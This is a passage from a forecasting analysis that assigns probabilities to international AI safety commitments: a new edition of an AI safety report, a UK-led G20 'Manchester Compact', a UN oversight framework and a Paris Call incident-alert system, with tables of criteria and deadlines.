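|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the willing finish it without everyone's agreement? | Yes | Only as a smaller agreement | A UN vote could pass a text, but oversight needs the main AI powers | Yes |
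| Is somebody clearly responsible? | The UK and Bengio, by precedent | The UK | No | No |
| Can governments and companies carry on as before? | Yes | Not if the text has much content | No | No, companies would report their own failures |
| Is there a public deadline? | No, but a summit opens in June 2027 | The UK's G20 presidency in 2027 | November 2027 | No |
| Has the work started? | Unclear | Yes | Barely | Partly, through existing arrangements |

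A forecast also needs a criterion that two people who disagree about the pledge could both apply. The probabilities below are judgements based on the records above and adjusted for the checklist.

| Outcome | What would count | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third edition | The official website offers a new full edition, not a Key Update | 20 June 2027 | 65% |
| Manchester Compact, whole G20 | The UK publishes a text under that name that every G20 member has endorsed | 31 December 2027 | 25% |
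| Manchester Compact, smaller group | The same, with at least ten G20 members, whether or not the rest join | 31 December 2027 | 60% |
| UN framework | UN member states adopt a text on AI risks that names an independent body to oversee it | 23 November 2027 | 4% |
| Paris Call alerts | At least three signatory governments confirm that a shared alert system for AI incidents is running | 31 December 2027 | 20% |

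The third edition does best on the checklist, and the record of promised assessments suggests a starting estimate of about 83%. The forecast is lower than that because nobody seems to have promised this edition publicly, no update has followed the second one, and no new contract for the writers is known. The last contract began about eight months before publication, so work on an edition for the Geneva summit should have started by now. But contracts are an unreliable sign, since the UK signed the first one three months after the interim report came out. A notice of a new contract would justify raising the forecast to about 85%. If there is no contract, update or announcement by March 2027, 40% would be more reasonable.

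The UN panel's next report is another reason for caution, because it is due a month before the Geneva summit and ministers may decide that one report is enough.

Andy Burnham, the UK's prime minister, wants the G20 to agree the Manchester Compact during the British presidency. In September, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he was pitching Britain as an honest broker. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the Compact's four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and the public should have reason to trust that AI is a force for good.

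The UK needs both the United States and China to agree, as *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues. The American government has recently avoided agreements of this kind. A text it could accept might include little about outside checks, so the 25% is mostly the chance of a vague compact. The chance of the whole G20 agreeing to require independent testing of frontier models would be closer to 5%. An agreement among a smaller group is much easier, because the UK can publish whatever willing members sign.

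Governments might not follow even a signed compact. Going by the scores for Rio, any one member has about a 50% chance of fully complying, and a lower chance if the text is demanding.

One part of the British plan is due much sooner. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The UK can do this alone and set the deadline itself, so an 85% chance that it publishes on time seems fair. Publication would be almost no evidence about whether other countries will adopt the standards.

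UN secretary-general António Guterres asked member states on 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year and to put independent oversight in place (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

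Guterres's call for an AI risk framework within a year is a request, so no government will have broken its word if nothing happens. He also leaves office at the end of 2026, as The Munich Eye's *Antonio Guterres urges AI risk framework within a year at Barbados summit* notes, so someone else would have to pursue the framework for most of the one-year period. He was less specific the day after the summit. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council countries should be "working toward" a framework.

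*Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier* (Linford, 2026) reports that twenty countries and the EU asked the UN in September for an AI watchdog that could verify compliance. The United States and China were not among them. That same month, President Trump gathered technology executives to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

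The General Assembly could outvote the objectors, as it did when it appointed the scientific panel. But the UN took 309 days to get from creating that panel to a preliminary report, and producing a report is far easier than establishing oversight. A resolution that only opens negotiations on a framework is more likely, perhaps 20%. Forecasters should decide in advance whether that would count, because officials may well describe it as progress towards the goal.

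The Paris Call is a declaration on AI safety and security that governments and companies began signing on 9 November 2026. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) reports that the first six governments included France and Canada, and that more could still sign. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, with the UK and Japan among those added. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed.

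In the passage on alerts, signatories "are committed to" information sharing and early warning, and they call rapid alert systems essential. The details are much weaker. They "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". A single meeting would arguably satisfy that. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration lacks teeth.

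A few willing governments could set up an alert system without waiting for the others, and could build on their existing arrangements for cyberattacks. The attack on Hugging Face in July also gave them a good reason to. But they have no deadline, and companies have obvious reasons to keep their failures private. Governments might also set up a system and keep it secret, in which case this forecast would resolve as a no even though the pledge had been kept.

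The forecast covers only whether the system exists, because outsiders would find it much harder to check whether anyone uses it.
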